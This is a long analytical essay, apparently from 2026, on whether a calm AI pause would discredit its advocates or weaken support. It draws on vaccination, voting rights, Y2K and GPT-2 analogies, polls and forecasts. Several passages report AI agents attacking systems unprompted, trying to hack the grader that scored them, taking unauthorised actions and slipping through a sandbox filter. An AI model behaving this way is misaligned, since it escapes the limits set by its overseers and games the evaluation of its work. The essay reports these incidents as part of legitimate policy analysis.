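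Within hours of the decision, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked. Researchers disagree about what happened to turnout. The political scientists Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White found no substantial fall in Black or Hispanic turnout through 2016, and the economist Kyle Raze found no relative fall in Black turnout. In 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for voting rights, reported that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout had grown almost twice as fast in places freed from oversight as in similar places elsewhere.

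The Brennan Center's data run to 2022, so they may capture effects that took years to develop. But Black turnout was unusually high when Barack Obama ran in 2008 and 2012, and the turnout gap would probably have widened afterwards anyway. If his candidacy had a larger effect in the South, some of the decline that the comparison links to the court's ruling would be due to his absence from the ballot. Campaigns against the new rules may also have brought out voters whom those rules would otherwise have discouraged. Turnout also doesn't measure some of the harm that oversight prevented, such as district boundaries that stop minority voters from electing the candidate they prefer. Because the evidence is mixed, neither side has had to concede. The House of Representatives passed bills to restore oversight in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate did not.

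### Vaccination when the disease is rare

Health agencies measure vaccination every year, so we can see whether people keep vaccinating as a disease disappears and returns. Before the measles vaccine arrived in 1963, the disease infected three to four million Americans and killed 400 to 500 each year. In 2000 the United States declared measles eliminated, meaning it no longer spread continuously within the country. Coverage among children starting school still stayed around 95% for most of the next two decades. Schools required the vaccine, so most parents had a reason to vaccinate their children even if they did not fear measles.

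Vaccination coverage then fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted medical appointments and made vaccines a political issue, so the rarity of measles was not the only cause of the decline and may not have been the main one.

A fall of less than three percentage points matters because measles is very contagious. If one patient would infect R people in a population without immunity, an outbreak dies out once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. For measles, R is about 15, so the threshold is about 93%. Vaccination rates in some places are also lower than the national average. In Gaines County, Texas, where a large outbreak began in January 2025, nearly 18% of children starting school had an exemption from at least one vaccine.

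The United States confirmed more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, the most in over thirty years, and three people died. By the end of January 2026, an outbreak in South Carolina had grown larger than the one in Texas, and the country confirmed over a thousand more cases in the first two months of the year. New Mexico gave nearly twice as many measles vaccinations in the weeks after the Texas outbreak spread there as in the same period of 2024. But many of those doses may have gone to people who had always accepted the vaccine and were catching up, so the rise does not show that opponents changed their minds.

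Whooping cough vaccination coverage in Britain fell from almost 80% to about 30% in the mid-1970s, after doctors reported cases of brain damage that they thought the vaccine had caused. Parents in 1975 had heard about injured children, but few had seen a child with severe whooping cough. Two epidemics followed, with more than 100,000 reported cases. Coverage recovered slowly and did not pass 90% until the early 1990s. Later research did not confirm that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage.

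Some parents who refuse a vaccine think the disease was never serious, which is an example of the preparedness paradox. Others may know it is dangerous but rely on everyone else's immunity, so even a tiny risk from the vaccine seems larger than the risk from the disease. Vaccination rates don't show how many parents refuse for each reason.

### Which protections last

| Protection | Main cost | Organised opponents | What keeping it required | Return of harm |
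|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA rules | Slower research, expensive laboratories | Scientists, later companies | No vote; NIH could change the rules | None seen |
| Virus funding pause | About twenty projects delayed | Some virologists | No vote, but officials had promised a replacement | Hard to trace |
| Federal approval of voting rules | Delay and loss of local control | Some of the places covered | A vote in Congress every 5 to 25 years | Slow and disputed |
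| Measles vaccination | A clinic visit, rare side effects | Anti-vaccine groups | Consent from each new generation of parents | Visible within a few years |

Four cases are too few to isolate the effect of any one feature, but some simple explanations don't fit them. Low cost doesn't guarantee that a protection will last, since measles vaccination costs a family very little and coverage still fell. A protection that needs regular votes doesn't necessarily lapse either. Congress renewed the voting rules each time, and preparing for a vote made it gather evidence that the danger remained. Opponents ended the oversight through the courts instead.

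Organised opposition seems to matter more than public belief. In three of the four cases, a small group of officials or judges made the decision after people with a direct interest pressed them to. The Montreal Protocol has lasted partly because cheap substitutes left few companies with a reason to fight it. Vaccination is different because millions of parents decide separately, so a change in public belief can weaken the protection without any change in the law.

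Quick, visible harm helps people correct a mistake, but only after somebody has suffered. It brought some families back to the measles vaccine within weeks. Defenders of voting oversight have had no comparable signal. A ban on an experiment that might cause one disaster in a century could lapse for decades before anyone learned whether it was needed.

Matthew Barnett, a critic of unfalsifiable warnings about AI, divides moratoria on technology into those that soon ended and those that became lasting bans. He puts the 1974 moratorium and the 2014 virus pause in the first group. In the second he puts bans on human cloning and the 1958 halt to nuclear tests above ground, which led to a treaty in 1963. The nuclear example fits the second group less well, because the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, the United States followed, and the two countries signed the treaty only after another round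 of tests.

In both moratoria that ended quickly, the scientists affected wanted to go back to work, and officials relied on scientists for advice about when it was safe. There was also a specific task to finish, which was to write rules. Cloning a human being has few influential supporters, and many people oppose it for moral reasons that years without an accident don't weaken. The same is true of germ warfare. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after Asilomar. The convention is still in force.

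A temporary halt can also become permanent if a strong movement already wants it to. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on plans to keep its nuclear power stations running longer. The country had a large, decades-old anti-nuclear movement, and within months parliament voted to close every reactor. The last three shut down in April 2023, although no German reactor had suffered a comparable accident.

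## Would a quiet AI pause discredit its advocates?

The researcher Katja Grace thinks AI development should pause as soon as possible. In a 2026 post, she listed the reasons people had given her for waiting, including one worry that she doubted. The worry was that the public might turn against the idea if AI did not seem close to destroying the world during a pause, and that any kind of AI safety work would then become harder, especially if the pause had hurt the economy.

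Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, agrees with her and describes the rival plan. Its supporters would wait to pause until AI reaches human level, because they do not expect it to be catastrophically dangerous before then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists a related risk, that a pause comes too early, people decide it was pointless, and they are less willing to pause later, when it would have helped. In that case the early pause would indeed have prevented nothing, but people would be wrong to conclude that there was no danger ahead.

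The worry depends on four premises:

1. Nothing alarming happens during the pause.
2. People take the calm as proof that the danger was exaggerated.
3. They blame the people who asked for the pause.
4. The blame makes them less willing to listen to later warnings.

Four steps can each be likely even though all four together are unlikely. If each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before it, all four would happen about 24% of the time. That figure is only an illustration, and advocates could lose credibility in other ways, for example if people blamed them for a recession that began during the pause.

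### Incidents during a pause

A pause on building new AI models would leave existing ones in use. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some attackers used open models. Anyone can download and keep these, so they would remain available during a pause.

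Companies would probably also keep testing their existing models, and tests can go wrong. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a case at OpenAI, the main rival of his company, Anthropic. In the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The agents hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

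Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that was just as badly behaved could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That catastrophe would need such a swarm, and an effective pause would keep anyone from building it. A long pause would therefore most likely lead to some smaller incidents and no catastrophe.

People already disagree about what the small incidents mean. Amodei expected many to dismiss the OpenAI case because it did so little harm. A week later the commentator Andrew Sharp called its fallout "exceptionally limited" (Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*). The software developer Armin Ronacher accepts Amodei's observations and shares many of his concerns, but does not expect AI to cause human extinction even if nobody slows down (Ronacher (2026), in *P(doom)*). Many researchers were much more troubled by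 the incident. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, they had sounded optimistic a few months earlier, and the Hugging Face hack was the main reason their mood changed.

Bayes' rule can show how much a small incident should matter. Suppose that if the danger is real, there is a 90% chance of at least one worrying incident during a year's pause. If the danger is not real, the chance is still 60%, because ordinary faults and criminals cause incidents too. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the danger is real should become 60% confident after an incident and 20% confident after a year without any. On these figures, a quiet pause would be much worse for the advocates than one with a few incidents, unless companies had used the pause to fix the weaknesses that cause incidents.

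Incidents also differ in which warnings they support. OpenAI's agents chose targets for themselves, which is some evidence for warnings about losing control of AI. In the attacks that Britain's security centre reported, people were using AI to commit crimes, which supports warnings about misuse. An advocate who counted those attacks as evidence of rogue AI would deserve criticism.

Small incidents could also protect the advocates' reputation with people who never do this arithmetic. In the hurricane experiments, a near miss with visible damage did not reassure people the way a harmless one did. But those participants were comparing one storm with another. Someone who has heard that AI may kill everyone might see a few hacked servers and decide that the danger was never any greater than that.

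### Forecasts with a date

Most warnings about AI don't include a date, so a calm year or two is weak evidence against them. But some forecasters have given dates, and a date makes it easier to say that a warning failed.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, regularly updates its forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, using two milestones. The first, an automated coder, arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The table combines dates from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

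| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

In November the forecasters moved their dates mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive of their August forecasts, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. Forecasters should change their minds when they are surprised, but people who hear several dates in one year may remember only that the dates changed.

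The November forecast is also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Suppose a worldwide pause began in the spring of 2027 and lasted two years. In January 2028 there would be no superhuman AI researcher, and critics could say the forecasters had been wrong. Nobody would know whether they were, because the condition would not have been met. In the same post, the forecasters themselves urge an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

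Many people would probably forget the condition, which appears in brackets in the text and is missing from the headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". But everyone would know about a worldwide pause while it lasted, whereas few people ever saw a Y2K repair. In early 2028 most people could probably still connect the missing AI with the ban on building it, much as most Americans credited the Y2K repairs in the first days of 2000. Ten years later they might have forgotten the ban but still remember the date and the headline.

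A short slowdown would cause a different problem, because nobody has defined "substantial". If the companies' delays added up to four months and no superhuman researcher had appeared by the end of 2027, critics would call the forecast a failure and its defenders could cite the delays. The forecasters could avoid this dispute by saying now how long a delay must be to count as substantial, and how far it would move their date. Somebody else could also record the delays, as AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) already does by listing news of company slowdowns next to the dated forecasts they affect.

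The forecast also concerns what AI will be able to do, and a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without harming anyone. Amodei's worry about a botnet is closer to a dated prediction of harm, because his window of 6 to 12 months ends in September 2027. He wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of it, so he would not strictly be wrong if nothing had happened by then. Sharp would probably still count it against him, since Sharp has already mentioned the botnet alongside Amodei's earlier warnings about unemployment and the end of civilisation.

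The political scientist John Mueller complains that people who give AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within ten years have made themselves impossible to refute. If humanity is still here in 2036, they can say they were "90 percent right" (Mueller (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*).

A calm decade would barely test a forecast that an AI disaster is unlikely but possible. If a forecaster puts the chance of disaster in that decade at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, the forecaster gives a calm decade a 90% chance and the sceptic gives it 99.9%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should afterwards give the forecaster about 47% of their trust and the sceptic 53%. The same is true of every forecast of an unlikely event, including an engineer's estimate that a dam has a 10% chance of failing, so it is not a sign of bad faith. But anyone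 who wants to know whether the 10% was reasonable has to examine the argument for it, because the calm decade is such weak evidence.

### What became of the GPT-2 warning

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text with several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version and held back the full one because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It described the decision as an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, and by then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

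Within days of the announcement, headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Sharp retells the episode in much the same way seven years later, writing that Amodei and his then colleagues at OpenAI believed GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release to the world". He leaves out the staged release and the harm OpenAI expected, which was spam. Because he lists the episode alongside Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe for civilisation, a reader could easily think that OpenAI had expected something similar from GPT-2.

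The warning about GPT-2 itself was largely a false alarm. Anyone could download the full model from November 2019, and no great wave of fake news followed. The nine quiet months before that are much weaker evidence, since most people did not have the full model. OpenAI's general concern was sounder, because criminals later used better models to write scams, but it came several years early, as a pause would in Bostrom's scenario.

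An AI pause would face a similar test when it ended and developers built the models they had put off. If those models proved safe, many people would decide that the pause had been unnecessary. They might be right, but researchers might also have used the pause to learn how to make the models safe, which is the purpose of pausing. In that case, the pause would have averted a real threat. This could hardly have happened with GPT-2, because OpenAI released the same model it had held back.

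Amodei's career is some evidence that a warning like this does limited damage to the people who give it. He now runs one of the leading AI companies, and his essay on slowing down dominated discussion of AI for weeks. But his influence owes more to Anthropic's success than to his record as a forecaster, so an advocate without a company might not have recovered as easily.

### AI as the new Y2K

Several commentators decided in 2026 that the fear of AI was exaggerated, without a quiet pause as evidence. On the left, Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but thinks fear of it created a spending frenzy that companies are now repeating with AI. On the right, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, links to his own article describing AI doom as Y2K, climate change and COVID combined. Lind (2026) compares the fear to the Covid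 panic in his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

A quiet pause would give these writers a new argument, but it could not make them lose trust in the advocates, because they have none now. The worry applies to people who take the danger seriously now and might later feel foolish.

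Comparing AI with Y2K does not always imply that the danger is imaginary. Loeb (2026), in *New Initials, Old Issues*, calls Y2K a challenge that was "successfully met" and criticises the habit of laughing at it. He draws a lesson for AI from the way people came to depend on computers they never saw, because these were built into power grids and banks to save money. The same is now happening with AI, even for people who refuse to use it. Loeb thinks talk of extinction could distract from this, so he is not an ally of those who want a pause to prevent it.

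*The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) has the subtitle "The nation needs to modernize, but safely", which recommends going ahead with care, roughly as organisations did in the 1990s. The title still sounds like another dismissal, and readers may take the comparison as an insult, given how most Americans now remember Y2K.

### Whom the public would blame

The people who wanted a pause in 2023 were easy to identify. That March, Elon Musk and hundreds of other people in technology signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories did not stop. Amodei still thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

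By autumn 2026 the heads of the leading companies were talking about slowing down. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. That July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

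Most of these people would deny that they had asked for a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Its members want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If a pause turned out to be quiet and expensive, Amodei could truthfully say he had only wanted to go more slowly, but I doubt many voters would notice the difference.

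Support from company heads makes it harder to portray the advocates as cranks, but it also makes their motives look worse. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it down. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) suspects that the industry spreads frightening stories because they attract attention and investment. Strom thinks the companies want a cartel that would protect them from financial collapse. Such critics can quote Amodei, who writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

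After a quiet pause, critics could accuse the heads of AI companies of lying about the danger for profit, which is a worse charge than being wrong. The World Health Organization faced a similar accusation after the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The charge would be more convincing if the pause had kept the leading companies ahead and new competitors out, and less convincing if those companies had lost a lot of money.

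People who distrust the advocates may still believe AI is dangerous. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Strom rejects the extinction warnings but worries that governments and companies will use AI to control what people know. Neither would have reason to abandon all AI safety work after a quiet pause. Grace's informants feared that the backlash would harm safety work of any kind, which is the least plausible part of their worry.

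Advocates of a pause might also face little blame. Mueller expects that if humanity survives the next decade, few people will notice that the warnings did not come true. Many Americans remember Y2K as exaggerated without blaming those who prepared for it. David Sencer lost his job over the 1976 swine flu vaccine, but that vaccine visibly harmed some people.

An AI pause would have victims too if AI is about to transform medicine. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. But nobody could name the patients who would have lived if a cure had come two years earlier, just as nobody could name the people whom the pause had saved from a catastrophe. Workers and investors who lost money would know they had been harmed, so they would be more likely to lead a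 backlash.

### Would people ignore the next warning?

The years since 2023 are a rough test, because many people warned about AI that year, developers did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, written in January, Amodei (2026) says that some of the least sensible voices then became the most prominent, a backlash followed, and by 2025–2026 political decisions were mostly about AI's opportunities and seldom about its risks. He blames quasi-religious language and extreme demands more than the lack of a disaster. He was criticising rival advocates and cites no polls, but his description of the change in politics is fair.

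This backlash happened without a pause, so advocates who wait to protect their credibility may lose it anyway, because any warning before a disaster is followed by a period of calm.

The loss was also brief. Within eight months of Amodei's essay, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed their statement, and he was calling for a slowdown himself. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. New evidence made people listen again, whatever they had thought of the warnings in 2023.

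A long worldwide pause could make this kind of recovery harder. Faster progress and more capable agents revived the warnings in 2026, and a pause would prevent both. If the public lost patience in the second year, the advocates could point only to old incidents and small new ones. They would need evidence from elsewhere, such as experiments on existing models.

Grace has a different argument against the worry. She thinks one pause would make another much easier, because a major obstacle today is the belief that pausing is impossible, and a pause would show people that governments can control the pace of AI. COVID-19 is the obvious counterexample. Governments learned in 2020 that they could close whole countries, and many people came away determined that it should never happen again. But lockdowns kept people from their friends and their work, whereas a halt on training new models would let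 them keep the AI they already use, so they would have less to resent unless the economy suffered badly.

Research on the cry-wolf effect suggests that people pay moderately less attention after repeated false alarms, but it offers little evidence about the effect of a single large one. My guess is that advocates of a pause would lose some influence for a few years if it passed quietly, but people would probably still respond to a new danger they could see. This is only limited reassurance, because the advocates want people to act before the danger is visible.

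### If the sceptics are right

If AI was never going to cause a catastrophe, advocates of a pause would deserve to lose some credibility. People who worry that a quiet pause would discredit them are assuming that the loss would be unfair.

Mueller bases his case on a century of failed predictions. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving towards a nuclear war: "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Critics of the 2023 letter used the same kind of argument. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* cites the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds against humanity surviving the century at about three to one.

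Nobody can excuse Morgenthau's failed prediction by saying that people heeded his warning, since he said that heeding it would not help. His failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain of doom. A list of failed predictions is weaker evidence against someone who gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a critic collected 50 predictions of doom, all of which had failed. By the statistical rule of three, up to 6% of such predictions could still be true. If warnings about AI were typical of the list, the list would count against an estimate of 10% but not one of 5%.

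The list is also not a fair sample. Critics pick predictions that failed, and if a prediction of human extinction had come true, no one would be alive to list it. Some of the entries may describe threats that were averted. Mueller approvingly quotes a newspaper editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", which an advocate of an AI pause could also quote. If restraint is why armies seldom used chemical weapons in the Second World War, the people who warned about those weapons may have contributed to that restraint.

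The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case because theirs is about AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies take decades to change the world because companies and institutions adopt them slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, and they reject the idea that its progress will suddenly accelerate. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society resilient to many kinds of accidents and attacks.

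METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests that AI is already accelerating AI research, which is evidence against part of this view. It does not refute the claim that hospitals, courts and factories will be slow to change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about control as well, a pause would delay the benefits of AI and prevent no catastrophe. People who then called the warnings exaggerated would be correct, and this would not be a case of the preparedness paradox.

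How much credibility the advocates should lose would still depend on what they had said. Paul Berg kept his reputation after accepting that the warning about recombinant DNA had overstated the danger. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that some or all of the risks he described might never happen, so he is less exposed than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A quiet pause would not test this, because nobody would have built such an AI. Their claim would be disproved if somebody later built one with those methods and everyone survived.

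A worldwide pause would delay finding out which side is right. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and the AI Futures Project has staked its reputation on its 2027 forecast. If development continues, events will soon support one side. Ronacher wrote down his view in September 2026 to look back at in a year or two. If governments stop AI development before then, he will find that nothing terrible happened, but he will not know whether he was right.

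## Would support for continuing a quiet AI pause weaken?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their AI training twice. These pauses were voluntary and short, so they are a limited guide to a long pause required by law, but they are real cases to which people have already reacted.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. OpenAI had already committed in that policy to pausing at this level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused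 AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while staff tested smaller ones.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic then paused some training too, because its models had taken unauthorised actions. It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models.

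On 20 September an OpenAI agent found a gap in its sandbox's internet filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company halted training and testing of its newest models and abandoned the run involved, while ChatGPT carried on as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. On 25 September OpenAI said publicly that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). Training restarted on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

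Anthropic's second pause is the only one of the four that did not follow an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. According to the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company would use the time mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

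Some people welcomed the pauses. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said on X that the August pause was a positive sign and could guide how companies handle safety concerns.

Many of the critics doubted that the pauses were real or long enough. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that some internet users asked what evidence outsiders could see, and that one suspected companies would start using safety to explain disappointing training runs. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a public claim if it were false. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety standard Anthropic wants other companies to copy is "woefully inadequate".

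President Trump objected to slowing down at all. He thinks the fears are overblown, and he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China. He did not base his objection on anything that had happened during a pause.

### What a company's pause can show about a public one

The four pauses were too short to test whether support weakens when nothing happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a threat is real, and that a real threat would have a 5% chance of striking in any one year. Six quiet weeks should lower their belief only to 49.9%. Americans took years to change their minds about Y2K. The pauses also required nothing of the public, since people kept the AI they already had, and no legislature had to vote to continue them.

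Decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic bear on whether companies remain willing to pause after an earlier pause. OpenAI paused for a second time about a month after announcing the first. Anthropic went from arguing that it did not need to pause to delaying a major training run within four months. New incidents explain much of this, so it is only weak evidence that pausing makes the next pause easier. It is better evidence that a company's willingness to pause does not run out after one attempt.

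OpenAI also became better at stopping its models. By November it could halt the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI also estimated that monitoring a model took about 20% as much computing power as running it. A government planning a longer pause would need to know both how to stop models and how much computing power monitoring them takes.

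If Anthropic's delayed model arrives in 2027 and behaves well, nobody will know whether the version planned for November would have behaved worse, because Anthropic never trained it. The company could leave some evidence by publishing which flaws its staff found during the six weeks, and which of them the original plan would have missed. Such a list would resemble the Y2K test records that firms had in early 2000 and mostly never used. It could not prove that a disaster had been on the way, but it would be much better evidence than the new model's good behavior alone.

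### Polls on slowing AI

American polls have found broad support for developing AI more slowly.

| Poll of Americans | What people chose between | For caution | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Supporting or opposing a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slowing AI development down or speeding it up | 72% | 8% |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
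| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Developing superhuman AI only once it is proven safe, or never; or developing it fast and without regulation | 64% | 5% |

YouGov's figures are ranges because it tried more than one wording. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for stricter control of AI, and the latter organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. All four polls came before the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support further.

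None of the questions mentioned a delayed medical treatment, a falling stock market or a Chinese company taking the lead, which made caution easy to support. Opposition was highest when YouGov asked about a specific measure with a specific length, which suggests that some people who like the idea of going slower dislike specific proposals to do so.

None of the polls asked about continuing a pause. A better question would describe a year in which companies did not train more capable models and no disaster occurred, then ask whether the pause should continue. Half the respondents could also read about a specific danger that researchers had found before the pause. If support for continuing were much higher in that half, advocates would know that evidence of danger can make up for the lack of a disaster.

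### Pause now, or save it for later?

People who favor pausing later assume that political willingness to pause is limited. If voters and governments will accept only a few months of delay, it seems best to use those months when AI is most dangerous and researchers have the most capable models to study. On this view, an early pause in which nothing happens wastes those months.

Grace doubts that the supply is fixed, since a first pause would build the means for a second. She also argues that nobody can stop AI development at a precisely chosen moment, because a halt takes time to arrange and the danger grows in the meantime. A commenter on her post listed the stages: winning support, working out how to monitor computer chips, negotiating, negotiating again after the first round fails, and probably waiting two more years for the agreement to start. Another replied that the US government could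 quickly achieve most of a halt by ordering the few large companies to stop.

Treaties are slow, which is a strong reason to start preparing for a pause early but a weaker reason to start the pause itself early. Governments could set up the monitoring and agree on the terms while companies keep training. Grace could answer that governments rarely finish such preparations until they have to use them.

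A country's lead over its rivals is certainly in limited supply. A commenter pointed out that people who say "we can only pause for a few months" usually mean a pause by one country whose rivals are a few months behind. If American companies give up three months of their lead now, they will have three months less to give up later. This is a reason to wait even if nobody misreads a quiet outcome. It no longer applies if the rivals pause too, so people who disagree about when to pause may really disagree about whether China would join.

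Other commenters brought up COVID-19. One was not sure that the world is as ready for a pandemic as it was in 2020, because the politics of restrictions had become more contentious. He thought that having taken a measure once helps the next time only if people agree, at the time and afterwards, that it was fair and worked well. Opponents of the restrictions had also had years to organise. Others replied that people would take a visibly deadlier virus more seriously whatever they thought of the last lockdown.

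The pandemic offers some evidence for both sides. England and France each imposed a second national lockdown in the autumn of 2020, months after the first, so the first had not made a second impossible. But deaths were rising again by then, and a government that wanted to repeat or extend a quiet AI pause might have no such figures to show. The lockdowns also suggest that resentment takes time to become organised, which would matter more for a pause of several years than for one of several months.

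Another commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to make a later one more or less probable. Those odds are not necessarily a reason to wait, because the size of the possible backlash matters as much as its probability. Suppose a later pause has a 30% chance of happening if nobody pauses now. If an early pause is equally likely to raise that chance to 40% or lower it to 20%, the average is still 30%, so the effect on a later pause is no reason to wait. If it is equally likely to raise the chance to 35% or lower it to 10%, the average falls to 22.5%, and the direct benefits of the early pause have to outweigh that loss. Nobody has measured the size or the probability of such a backlash.

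The commenter had in mind a "bad" pause in which the current risk is low, China catches up, and powerful interests point out how little the pause improved safety. Those interests could be right, in which case repeating such a pause would be a mistake, and losing support for it would not be an example of the preparedness paradox.

### What else would wear support down

People would also weigh what they were giving up under a pause, and some of those losses would grow every year. The losses, rather than the calm, might be the main reason people stopped supporting it.

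The largest loss from a pause may be medical. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Around 60 million people die each year, most of them from disease. If he is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, even a one-year delay could lead to millions more deaths. Once the first AI-designed cures arrived, many families could work out that a relative who died during the pause might have lived without it. Their anger might make it hard to pause again, even if the first pause had averted a catastrophe.

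Competition would put more immediate pressure on a national pause. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed the idea of OpenAI and its rivals voluntarily pausing together, but Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the companies may struggle to agree. A rival that carries on takes customers from those that paused, and if nothing goes wrong, the pause will seem to have been unnecessary.

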